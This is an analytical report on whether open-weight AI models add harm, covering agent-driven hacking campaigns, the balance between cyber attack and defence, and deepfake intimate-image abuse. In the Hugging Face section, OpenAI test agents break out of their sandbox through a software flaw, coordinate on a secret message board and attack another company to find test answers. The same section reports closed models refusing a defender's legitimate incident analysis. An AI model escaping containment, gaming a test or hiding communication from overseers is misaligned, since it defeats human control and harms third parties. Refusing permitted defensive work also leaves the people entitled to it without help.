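CrowdStrike's published report says the group installed a hidden way back into nine organisations. CrowdStrike also saw it trying passwords at a dozen or more others. The larger figure, 140 compromised targets, comes from what the company told a reporter, and Kapko (2026) put it in the headline of *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) explains that this number combines confirmed compromises with ones in which the company had only moderate confidence. The group's success rate was therefore somewhere between about 5% and 70%, a range too wide to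 use in any estimate of harm.

CrowdStrike was also more certain about some victims than others. It described extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and said that the group had "likely" compromised a third, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). As of early November, no government or victim had publicly confirmed any of this. A month later, the head of the Greek cybersecurity authority said that a known Chinese group was behind an attack on Greece's foreign ministry. This gave CrowdStrike's account some support, because it had reported an intrusion at an unnamed Greek government body. Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* argues that the two intrusions were the same, which is plausible, but CrowdStrike has not said so.

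A human operator directed the whole campaign, choosing the targets, setting the goals and stepping in at decision points with instructions in Chinese. A main agent (a language model that can act through software tools) divided the work among planning and working agents, which kept a shared record of their findings and tried another route when one failed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Many of those commands were probably wasted, but a small team could work on many more targets at once.

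Other attackers also used ARTEX. Microsoft linked it to Storm-0940, a separate China-aligned group, and CrowdStrike found it in attacks on South Korean financial institutions, probably by one person in China. On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about it. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* quotes the finding that Chinese models were "most prevalent" on consoles that attackers controlled, with DeepSeek's small Flash models well ahead of the rest. According to Soha's Vietnamese-language report, *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*, the FBI took this finding from outside security researchers.

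The two accounts of the alert disagree about one of its main examples, an attack on customers of a cloud backup service. The Vanguard USA writes that the attackers used it to gain access to more than 2,250 further organisations, while Soha, whose version is safer to rely on, describes unauthorised attempts to sign in to them.

Almost everyone reporting these campaigns has something to sell. CrowdStrike's advice to potential victims includes installing software such as its own Falcon sensor, as National Law Review notes, and other vendors end their reports with similar advice. Their findings can still be sound, since transcripts recovered from an attacker's own server are good evidence, but their commercial interest is a reason to rely more on the confirmed figures than on the estimates given to the press.

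### Downloaded weights or a hosted service

None of the accounts of these campaigns shows an attacker downloading a model such as DeepSeek and running it where nobody else can see it, though reports of the attacks often stress that the models are open. In the cases with the clearest evidence, the attackers used a hosted service.

The best evidence comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In May 2026, a hacker in Zhuhai, China, was using an AI agent running on DeepSeek to look for vulnerable systems when the agent accidentally exposed the hacker's entire working folder on the public internet. Settings in the folder show that the agent sent its requests directly to DeepSeek's API. The hacker had also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models through Alibaba's API.

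Amazon found something similar in the records of ARTEX agents that had connected to its decoy systems in October and early November. In the most prominent campaign, the agents stole API keys, the codes that let a customer use a hosted model and bill it to an account. The attackers used the stolen keys to pay for the model requests they made to find more keys, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. Someone running a downloaded model would have to pay for chips but would not need API keys.

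| Attackers | Model | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker in Zhuhai (Unit 42) | Mainly DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own API |
| Thieves of API keys (Amazon) | Various | Hosted services |
| Vapor Panda (CrowdStrike) | Mainly DeepSeek | Unclear; CrowdStrike's term is "commercially available" models |
| State-linked groups (TeamT5) | Often DeepSeek | Unclear |
| Attackers of schools and universities in Africa and Latin America (Kaspersky) | Unnamed | Unclear |

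Some details in the unclear cases could point to downloaded weights, but they could also fit a hosted model. TeamT5 said that hackers like DeepSeek partly because they can customise it and run it cheaply. But hackers can also customise a hosted model to some extent, with instructions and tools, and the low cost could be a low API price. In the case that the security company Kaspersky described, the model reportedly "runs on" the attackers' server. That could mean a local copy, or only that the program calling the model was on that server, which is how these tools usually work.

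If Vapor Panda did use DeepSeek's service, DeepSeek had the same control over the group's access as the developer of a closed model has. Failing to use that control would be a fault in how DeepSeek ran its service. DeepSeek could have run the same service without publishing the weights, and attackers would have had the same model at the same price.

Publishing the weights might still have contributed in two indirect ways. Competition among hosts may help keep the price of using the model down. Publication also limits what DeepSeek could achieve by banning hackers, because they could move to a less careful host or rent machines and run the model themselves. Somebody banned from Claude, by contrast, has to get another Claude account or settle for a different model. There is no recorded case of attackers leaving DeepSeek's service in this way, perhaps because DeepSeek has not yet forced them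 to.

### The software around the model

ARTEX came out in late July 2026. By late August, Google's security researchers were finding it in the incidents they investigated, and the Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 reports followed in October. CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that it had counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over. DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 were already available when ARTEX came out. The timing suggests that attackers needed convenient software for using existing open models more than they needed a better model, though newer models and growing familiarity with agents may also have contributed to the increase.

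ARTEX is a harness rather than a model. Its documentation suggests that it can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, or to any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface, iTnews reports, so an operator can switch models by changing a setting. In tests by the security company Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 tasks and tied with some set-ups that used closed models. Claude Opus solved 35 in Graphistry's own harness, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Graphistry sees this as evidence that the harness matters, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Because both the model and the harness differed, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

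The operator's own resources also mattered. In the Greek case, the operator gave the agent files stolen in 2022 and 2024, which contained credentials that the organisation had probably not changed. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, said the attackers still relied on stolen credentials and unpatched systems. Rohit Nambiar, one of the Google researchers, called the activity a "warning shot" from low-skilled attackers and said there was no evidence yet of hacking without a human in charge.

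The developer of ARTEX withdrew it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October because of the misuse. Vapor Panda began its campaign nine days later. Copies and a commercial version of ARTEX were already circulating, so the withdrawal had as little effect as withdrawing a model's weights would have had. A policy that covered only models would miss software like ARTEX.

### Would a closed model have served as well?

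Attackers had used a closed model for similar work a year earlier. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations that September. The targets included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got Claude to take part by passing the work off as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only at a few important decisions. This division of labour was much the same as in the Vapor Panda campaign. Anthropic said the attacks succeeded in a small number of cases.

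Other attackers have used American models since then. TeamT5 found that a group called Slime22 had used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's network by posing as an engineer authorised to do so. A Chinese company that sells hacking tools consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. Google's May 2026 threat report described criminals preparing a mass attack through a previously unknown software flaw. Google had high confidence that they had used AI to develop the code for it. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September commentary from the British defence think tank, cites Google's case among others and judges that most documented criminal activity up to then had used closed models.

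Closed models are capable enough to help attackers, who can sometimes deceive them, but the models' developers do block some misuse. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests from an account it believed was the Zhuhai hacker's, and that it had disabled the account before Unit 42 got in touch. Unit 42 thinks such obstacles probably led the hacker to choose DeepSeek. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, said that Chinese hackers want Western models but find their guardrails much harder to get past.

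Price probably matters too. AISI estimated that a range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In a single intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens, which at AISI's rates would cost roughly $1,190 with Opus and $17 with V4-Pro. Attacking 200 targets with the same effort would cost about $238,000 with Opus and $3,300 with V4-Pro. These figures are rough because most of the targets surely took less work and the mix of tokens would differ. An intelligence agency could afford either amount, but many criminals could afford only the smaller one. Price wouldn't matter to criminals with a supply of stolen API keys, since they wouldn't be paying for the tokens.

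On the available evidence, Vapor Panda could probably have run a similar campaign on a closed American model, though with more refusals, higher costs and a greater chance of losing its accounts partway through. The FBI's alert gives three reasons for the popularity of DeepSeek's Flash models, none of which requires the user to have the weights: they are capable, they are cheap, and they have no visible guardrails when a user presents the work as penetration testing.

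Attackers also mix products. The security company Deepwatch described a suspected state campaign in which DeepSeek V4-Pro did the reasoning and Anthropic's Claude Code carried out the commands. This campaign would be hard to classify as an attack with either an open or a closed model.

RUSI's judgement also needs some caution. It came a month before most of the ARTEX reports, and it concerns documented activity, which over-represents the closed services that report abuse. Investigators know about attackers' use of DeepSeek largely because of the attackers' mistakes, so a more careful group might never have appeared in the record. Vapor Panda's controller intermittently exposed its files, and the Zhuhai hacker's agent published its own files. In September another group left a server for AI agents called Cairn open to anyone, and Amazon read its records. IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes*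 reports that the Cairn agents found and used a previously unknown flaw in medical imaging software, but does not name the model behind them.

### The added harm so far

The number of attempts is the one of the three quantities in the marginal-risk formula that has most clearly increased. TeamT5's doubling, CrowdStrike's monthly counts and the number of organisations that Vapor Panda could attack at once all suggest an increase, although each figure is weak evidence by itself.

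The effect on the success rate is much less certain. The Zhuhai hacker used conventional means to steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 systems, but the autonomous attacks with DeepSeek all failed. Unit 42 stresses that they failed only because the targets happened to have safer settings. That is a fair warning, but most defences also work through safer settings. The Cairn agents had one striking success, but spent 16 hours on a single database without gaining control of it. As for damage, the South Korean attacks exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people, and nobody has published a figure for what Vapor Panda took.

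How much of the increase is due to open weights depends on the comparison. Cheap and permissive Chinese models have probably led to substantially more attacks than if attackers had only the well-guarded American services. But if the same Chinese companies had offered these models without publishing the weights, the known attacks would probably still have happened. The harm that publishing the weights is known to have added is therefore small so far. It could become much larger if Chinese developers put tighter restrictions on their services, or once open models can do what only the best closed ones can do now, because attackers would then have a strong reason to run their own copies.

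Investigators may already have some of the data needed to settle this question. An operator has to set the address where ARTEX sends its model requests, so a recovered console should show whether the model ran on a company's service or on a machine the attacker controlled. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* reports that Censys, a company that maps the internet, found 1,465 machines with exposed ARTEX consoles. Only about a tenth of them also ran another common attack tool, so many may belong to legitimate testers. Counting the model addresses on the consoles that clearly belonged to attackers would provide better evidence about the role of open weights than any report published so far.

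Release dates would also help show how much publishing the weights matters. Moonshot opened its K3 service 11 days before it published the weights, and Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Publication would matter little if attackers took up such models as soon as the services opened to them, but a great deal if use rose only after the weights came out, or moved to other hosts when a developer banned accounts. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the companies that host their models could also help by publishing what abuse they find and what happens to the accounts they close, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do. DeepSeek did not reply to questions about TeamT5's findings.

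## Do open weights help cyber defenders more than attackers?

A model that finds software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the people who maintain the software. The signatories of the July 2026 letter on Microsoft's website see this as a reason for openness. They write that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders "need access to models with comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to threats. They add that open models let many teams find and repair vulnerabilities.

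A strong closed model gives a defender comparable capabilities too, so the signatories' case for open weights also depends on closed models being too expensive, too restricted or too likely to refuse requests for many defenders.

Amodei, replying on Anthropic's website, thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more. In his example from biology, a capable model might quickly help somebody make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while defending against that virus would take years. An important difference with software is that a company can write a fix once and copy it to any number of machines at almost no cost. Amodei did not claim to know the answer for cyberattacks, and he wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions. But testing a model can only show how well it finds and exploits flaws, and the balance between attackers and defenders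 also depends on how many hospitals install the fix.

Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, went further than Amodei, saying that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation answered that all models have vulnerabilities, and that people can fix the ones they can see. Gilbert was talking about flaws in the models themselves, which is a separate question from whether a model helps people fix flaws in other systems.

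### Finding, fixing and installing

Attackers have long had an advantage because they need only one serious flaw, while defenders have to find and repair all of them. Defenders could partly offset this by reading their own source code, which outsiders often could not see. The benefit of having the source code is shrinking. After its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) concluded that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without it.

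Finding a flaw is also easier than fixing it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest in which AI searched 54 million lines of code for flaws that the organisers had planted. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, it found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, so about a fifth of those it found went unfixed. Real flaws may well be harder to find than planted ones.

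Language models can produce plausible but wrong security reports in seconds that take experts hours or days to review, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). An attacker can also disguise a new vulnerability as a fix and submit it to an overworked maintainer. According to research cited in the paper, this trick costs about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and automated defences detect it around 62% of the time. Reliability also matters less to attackers, because an intruder whose program crashes can run it again, while a company cannot install a fix that takes down its payment system.

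One experiment is more encouraging for defenders. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) had AI agents compete in contests in which each side attacks the other's services while keeping its own running. When the researchers counted a defence as successful only if the service stayed available, they found no statistically significant difference between attack and defence, though this doesn't show that the two are equal. The contests also leave out the problem of getting fixes installed, because each contestant has only its own machines to repair and can do so at once.

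Outside a contest, each system's owner has to install the update, and hospitals, for example, are known to be slow at this. Some systems have no vendor to write one. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) warns that cheap automated attacks will reach niche and custom-built systems that hackers used to ignore because each one took too much work. If each attempt costs very little, attacking these systems can be worthwhile even when most attempts fail. The paper proposes giving defenders their own offensive agents. It also says that attackers can easily strip the safety training from open-weight models, so its argument gives some support to both sides of the open-weights debate.

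Finally, who benefits from open weights depends partly on who can afford to run the model. Attackers can use a cheap hosted model, as many did in 2026. Defenders who want to keep their data private have to run the model themselves, which takes suitable machines and people who know how to use them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Supporters of open weights most often cite the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July 2026 in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

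The attackers were AI agents running on closed OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal prototype. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, which measures advanced hacking ability. The company had made the models less likely to refuse and switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products to measure the most the models could do.

The test environment had no direct internet connection, and the models could install software packages only through an intermediary program called Artifactory. They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, exploited it, and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. According to OpenAI, the models then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test and searched for them. Fortune (2026) reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research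 later analysed how the agents had worked together through a secret message board.

The agents first took over a service that a customer of another company, Modal Labs, had left unsecured on the internet, and used it as a base. From there they sent Hugging Face a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in how the company processes datasets to run the agents' own code on one of its machines. They gained control of that machine, collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed, but they could try so many routes that a few worked. They reached a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models users download.

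Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to separate real threats from routine noise, detected the intrusion. Staff then had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the agents had done. They first sent the material to closed models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the models "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face complains in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

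So Hugging Face ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. Its analysis agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours rather than the usual days. Running the model locally also meant that the analysis sent no stolen credentials or attack data outside the company's systems. Staff had recovered some of the attacking agents' logs from the outside base, according to the company's later technical account, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes.

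Some press coverage gave GLM-5.2 too much credit. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* describes a company using a Chinese model to "rein in" the agent. Hugging Face says GLM-5.2 analysed the log, but the company removed the intruders by closing the two weaknesses, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. Hugging Face also changed its alarms so that a serious warning now reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests a slow human response over the weekend was part of the problem.

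### How far one case goes

The attack supplies the premise missing from the letter's argument, because a legitimate defender urgently needed a strong model, the leading closed models refused much of the work, and an open one did it. Keeping all weights private would not have prevented the attack, since the attacking models were closed. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting defenders while attackers still have capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage, which was plainly true in this case.

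But the case provides very little evidence about whether safeguards on closed models stop ordinary criminals. OpenAI had removed GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards for a test and then failed to contain the model, which attacked Hugging Face without anyone tricking it into doing so. An outside attacker using OpenAI's public service would have had to get past those safeguards.

GLM-5.2 will work with exploit code, which made it useful to Hugging Face and also makes it useful to attackers. Determining which side gains more would require counting both the investigations that such models speed up and the break-ins they make possible, and Hugging Face's investigation is only one case on the defenders' side.

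Hugging Face is also an unusual victim. Its business is distributing open models, it signed the July letter, and it has the hardware and staff to run a large model during an emergency. Under the company's post, one reader asked whether small teams without such machines would be "flapping in the breeze". Another replied that four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, could run GLM-5.2 well enough for this kind of work. If so, many medium-sized firms could afford the hardware, although an anonymous comment is weak evidence. They would still need someone to set up the model and interpret the results.

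A closed model with fewer restrictions could also have done the analysis, though Hugging Face would have had to send the log to an outside company. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack. That advice seems sound whether or not the next, stronger model should be published, because models like GLM-5.2 are already public.

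### When publication helps defence

Before open-weight frontier models existed, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) studied the more general question of when publishing research does more to help people prevent misuse than to help them commit it, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. The answer depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and partly on whether attackers would have made the same discovery anyway.

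Disclosing a single software flaw often favours defence, because its maker can usually repair it and criminals may already know about it. Shevlane and Dafoe noted that AI researchers had borrowed this conclusion from computer security, and warned against assuming that it held for AI research.

Their warning fits open weights well, because the effects of disclosing a single flaw are a poor guide to the effects of publishing a model that finds flaws. A maintainer who receives a report of a flaw knows exactly what to repair, and the person who found it can wait to publish until the repair is ready. Publishing a model gives both attackers and defenders the ability to find flaws in thousands of programs, without a list of what needs repairing. Defenders have to run the model on each program, check what it finds and write the fixes, while attackers can start the same search on the same day.

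If other developers are about to publish similar models, attackers will soon have the ability anyway, so Shevlane and Dafoe's other condition can still favour publication.

### More searching on both sides

More capable AI lets both attackers and defenders search harder for software flaws. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the balance changes when both sides invest more. It uses contest success functions, formulas that relate each side's investment to its chance of winning. In its simple model of cyberattacks through undiscovered flaws, growing investment on both sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

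A small example shows why this can happen. Suppose a program has ten flaws. Attackers find each one with probability a, and defenders find and fix each one with probability d. The target has installed any given fix with probability s. An attacker can use a flaw that it has found and that the target has not repaired, so the probability of having at least one usable flaw is:

1 − (1 − a(1 − ds))¹⁰

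| Attackers find (a) | Defenders find and fix (d) | Target installs (s) | Chance of at least one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100% | 9% |
| 10% | 10% | 100% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 94% |
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 100% | 9% |
| 90% | 50% | 100% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 99% | 80% | 90% |

All the inputs are invented. The top five rows assume that both sides are equally good at finding flaws and that every fix gets installed. When both are weak, attackers seldom find anything. As both improve, attackers at first find more flaws that defenders have missed, but once both are very good, defenders have repaired nearly everything an attacker could find.

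The sixth row supports the letter's signatories. Defenders with a much weaker model than the attackers' almost always leave a flaw open, so comparable capability matters. The last row supports Amodei's doubts, because even an easily copied fix protects only those who install it. Both sides find 99% of the flaws, but the target fails to install one fix in five, which raises the attacker's chance of success from 9% to 90%.

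The formula assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders if they search first but protects them less if they search last. Nobody knows where real software falls in the table. The 77% from DARPA's contest is above the halfway point, where better models start to help defenders, but the contest's flaws were planted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves the question open and says the outcome depends partly on choices about who gets access to models.

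### Four to seven months to install an update

Whether the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured gives defenders enough time depends mostly on how quickly organisations install updates.

Suppose a closed model finds a serious flaw on the day of its release, and the software's maker sends out an update one month later. The number of systems without the update then halves every h months. If open models can find the flaw L months after the closed model's release, the share of systems still exposed at that point is (1/2)^((L − 1)/h). The installation speeds below are invented.

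| Time for half of the remaining systems to update (h) | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 3 months | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | 84% | 71% |

Organisations that update quickly gain a lot if open models take seven months to catch up instead of four. The extra three months do little for organisations that take a year to update half their systems, which are badly exposed either way. To have 90% of systems updated by the time open models catch up, half of them would have to install the update within about 27 days if the lag is four months, or 55 days if it is seven.

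The situation is probably worse than the table shows in one respect. Attackers can find the flaw that an update repairs by comparing the new version of the program with the old one. State-linked and criminal groups already use AI to analyse disclosed vulnerabilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Systems without the update are therefore in danger from the day it comes out, whether or not an open model could have found the flaw by itself. Withholding weights protects people mainly before the update appears, when attackers would have to discover the flaw from scratch.

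The lag may also keep shrinking, so a defender planning a year of updates should not count on it staying the same. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in July, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model.

Defenders get a head start only if they can use the closed models during those months. If the models refuse security work, as they did for Hugging Face, defenders have to wait for the open models, which attackers get on the same day.

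### Access for chosen defenders

Developers of closed models can give defenders a head start by offering their strongest cyber models to selected organisations first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. OpenAI has a programme called Daybreak and another, Trusted Access for Cyber, that defenders can apply to join. In these programmes, the developers assess the customer as well as the request, which makes it harder for an attacker to pose as security staff.

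Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, recommended this approach after the Hugging Face attack. He told CNA that the American developers should move from refusing everyone alike to "controlled capability allocation". Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, objected that all defenders, "not just a few selected ones", need more powerful models, especially open models.

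His own company's experience is good evidence for his argument. OpenAI announced that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. If such a prominent platform was not already in the programme, a regional hospital or a town council is unlikely to be among the first admitted, and might not think to apply until it needs help.

American developers also cannot promise foreign defenders continued access to their models. When the US government began to relax its June 2026 export order on Mythos 5, it restored access for US organisations first. A bank in Nairobi could have lost the model under that order even if it had passed all of Anthropic's checks.

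How much this exclusion matters depends on the software. If the maintainers of a widely used program have early access, they can repair it for everyone, including hospitals and foreign banks outside the programme. A few hundred well-chosen maintainers might protect far more people than a general release would. But they cannot protect a payroll system that a town council commissioned fifteen years ago, because no defender outside the council will look for its flaws. Unless the owner of such a system gets a capable model, an attacker is likely to be the first to examine it with one.

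Open weights would let the owner of a custom or neglected system search it for vulnerabilities without asking a developer or a government for access. An owner without suitable machines could pay a hosting company to run the model. Many owners would still not do this because they lack staff or money. Attackers need far less preparation, so soon after a release they will probably gain more from these systems than the owners do. Broad access has the best chance of favouring defence in well-maintained software, but the maintainers of that software are also the easiest to reach through a programme that gives access only to selected defenders.

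## How did open image and video models come to be used for intimate-image abuse?

An image generator gives the person pictured no means of defence, so for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) there is little defensive benefit to weigh against the abuse. The main questions are how much abuse open models have added and whether closed models would have added less. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues called the added risk considerable. Researchers have since learned much more about who makes these images and how, mostly by counting models and requests, because nobody can count the images themselves.

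### Who does what

A person can make such an image without knowing anything about AI, because other people have already done the difficult work. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain of five groups. Its figures are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Group | Rough number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Tens | Train a general image or video model and publish its weights |
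| Distribution platforms | Tens | Store models and variants, and help people find them |
| Modifiers | Thousands | Fine-tune models on sexual material or on pictures of a particular person, and share the variants |
| Applications | Hundreds | Put a model behind a website or app that anybody can use |
| Users | Millions | Supply a photograph and ask for an image |

Modifiers often download each other's variants, change them and upload the results to the same platform, where others may change them again. Users with some technical skill can skip the applications and run a downloaded variant at home.

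Kamachee and colleagues call developers and platforms critical bottlenecks because there are so few of them. This seems right for unreleased models. Once a model is public, a regulator can only act on platforms, applications and users.

Much of the chain also has harmless uses. An illustrator can use the same techniques to teach a model her own style, and adults can use them to make erotic pictures of people who do not exist. This overlap makes the abuse harder to measure, because a researcher who finds a sexual model variant often cannot tell what people do with it.

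### Two releases in 2022

People made fake nudes long before this chain existed. Some websites claim to have sold AI-generated ones since 2018, according to the computing association USENIX. But Photoshop took skill and time, and the early AI tools were inflexible or produced pictures that few people would mistake for photographs.

Two models released in 2022 removed most of these limits, and their developers handled them in nearly opposite ways. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 came out in April and produced roughly photographic pictures from short descriptions far more reliably than earlier models. OpenAI kept the weights private. It filtered sexual material out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and the names of celebrities, checked the finished pictures, and suspended users who behaved suspiciously. When somebody found a way around these measures, the company could change them for everyone.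 Researchers got some sexual pictures from DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make intimate images of particular people.

Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion that August. The company had trained it on LAION-5B, a huge, weakly filtered collection of web images that included pornography and, as researchers later found, child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The release came with usage terms and a filter that detected sexual images. Stability could not enforce the terms because it could not see how people used their copies. Anyone who downloaded the model could also switch off the filter.

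At first, most people who misused Stable Diffusion made pictures of celebrities. In September, researchers released a method for teaching an image model a new face from three to five photographs, so a page from a school yearbook or a stranger's holiday pictures were now enough to make images of someone. The method works by training the model further, which people could do with Stable Diffusion but not with DALL-E 2. Volunteers also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pornography and built simple interfaces for it. Businesses then used the results to run websites that produce a picture within minutes.

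ActiveFence, an online safety company, estimated that discussion threads about making intimate images of private individuals increased by 400% between 2022 and 2023. Graphika, a firm that studies online networks, found that 34 providers of such images had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. These figures are consistent with Stable Diffusion having caused a surge, but the providers do not usually disclose which model they use, and some were operating before Stable Diffusion was released.

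The two releases differed in training data and monitoring as well as openness, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference mattered. The data clearly mattered a good deal, since Stability's next version, also open but trained on filtered pictures, attracted far less sexual use. Openness mattered mainly after the release, because it let thousands of people add abilities the original model lacked and left Stability unable to do anything about these additions.

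### 34,439 variants of real people

The modifiers are the easiest group to study because many share their work publicly. For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected the descriptions of every model variant labelled "Celebrity" on Civitai up to December 2024. These variants nearly always produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person, who is usually named in the variant's title.

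They found 34,439 of these variants, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total, an average of about 430 each. The first appeared in November 2022, the month Civitai opened. Users added almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone.

Many of the people depicted are not conventional celebrities. More than a thousand variants had labels linking the person to Instagram, and one of these people had fewer than 10,000 followers. Someone with a good home computer can make a variant from as few as 20 photographs in as little as 15 minutes, so even people with a modest online presence can become targets.

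The uploads came from 2,804 accounts. Half had shared a single variant, while one had shared 975. Users could tip the creators, but the tips totaled only about $1,500, so they can have motivated few creators. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning the most active uploaders would help, which is plausible, but it would still leave about 1,400 people who had each made one variant, perhaps of someone they knew.

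The study's best-known figure, that 96% of the variants depicting identifiable people are of women, comes from a separate sample. Hawkins and colleagues examined 15,349 of the more popular variants of two model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. From their names and descriptions, they judged that 2,083 variants depicted identifiable people and that 2,008 of those depicted women.

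None of this shows how many intimate images people made. One download may lead to no images or to thousands, and a variant of an actress can also produce non-sexual pictures of her. Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures themselves, for ethical reasons, so they inferred each variant's purpose from its labels and description. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants had the label "sexy", but only 0.2% had "nude". The 0.2% almost certainly understates how many were used to make nude images, because Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people on its pages, which gave uploaders a reason not to disclose that purpose. The 96% figure is also hard to explain if most users only wanted ordinary pictures of famous people, since about half of famous people are men.

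The study also gives some evidence on marginal risk. When Flux came out in August 2024, Stable Diffusion had been out for two years, and anyone who wanted to make fake nudes with an open model could already do so. Uploads of "Celebrity" variants still jumped that month. By December, 44% of the Flux variants on Civitai that Hawkins and colleagues examined depicted identifiable people. Some of these uploaders would no doubt have used Stable Diffusion without Flux, but the jump suggests that a better open model adds to the problem even when a worse one is freely available.

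Hugging Face had almost 200 such variants in the same study, far fewer than Civitai. After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment processors, users uploaded more than 5,000 saved copies to Hugging Face, 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them, according to Kamachee and colleagues. When Transformer asked about this for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company replied that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and invited people to report any they knew of.

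Removing the models appears to have had some effect, although people often cite this episode to show that removal is pointless. The 5,000 variants that reappeared on Hugging Face were about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai five months before the ban. Others surely survive in private collections, but people have to know where to look for them.

### From pictures to video

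Open video models reached a similar stage in 2025. To find out which ones people use for sexual material, Kamachee and colleagues started with the ten families of general-purpose open-weight video models that had more than 10,000 downloads on Hugging Face in the month before 8 October 2025. They searched for each family's name in six large Reddit forums about AI pictures and video (three of them devoted to sexual content), in the models on Civitai and on a site that archives Civitai's models, and in the videos on Civitai. For each of these three sources, they calculated each family's share of the sexual results and its share of the rest.

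| Model family | Reddit: sexual (other) | Models on Civitai and the archive: sexual (other) | Videos on Civitai: sexual (other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 40% (16%) | 62% (41%) | 94% (91%) |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 46% (24%) | 8% (9%) | No data |
| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 6% (9%) | 16% (24%) | 5% (3%) |
| The other seven together | 8% (52%) | 14% (26%) | 1% (6%) |

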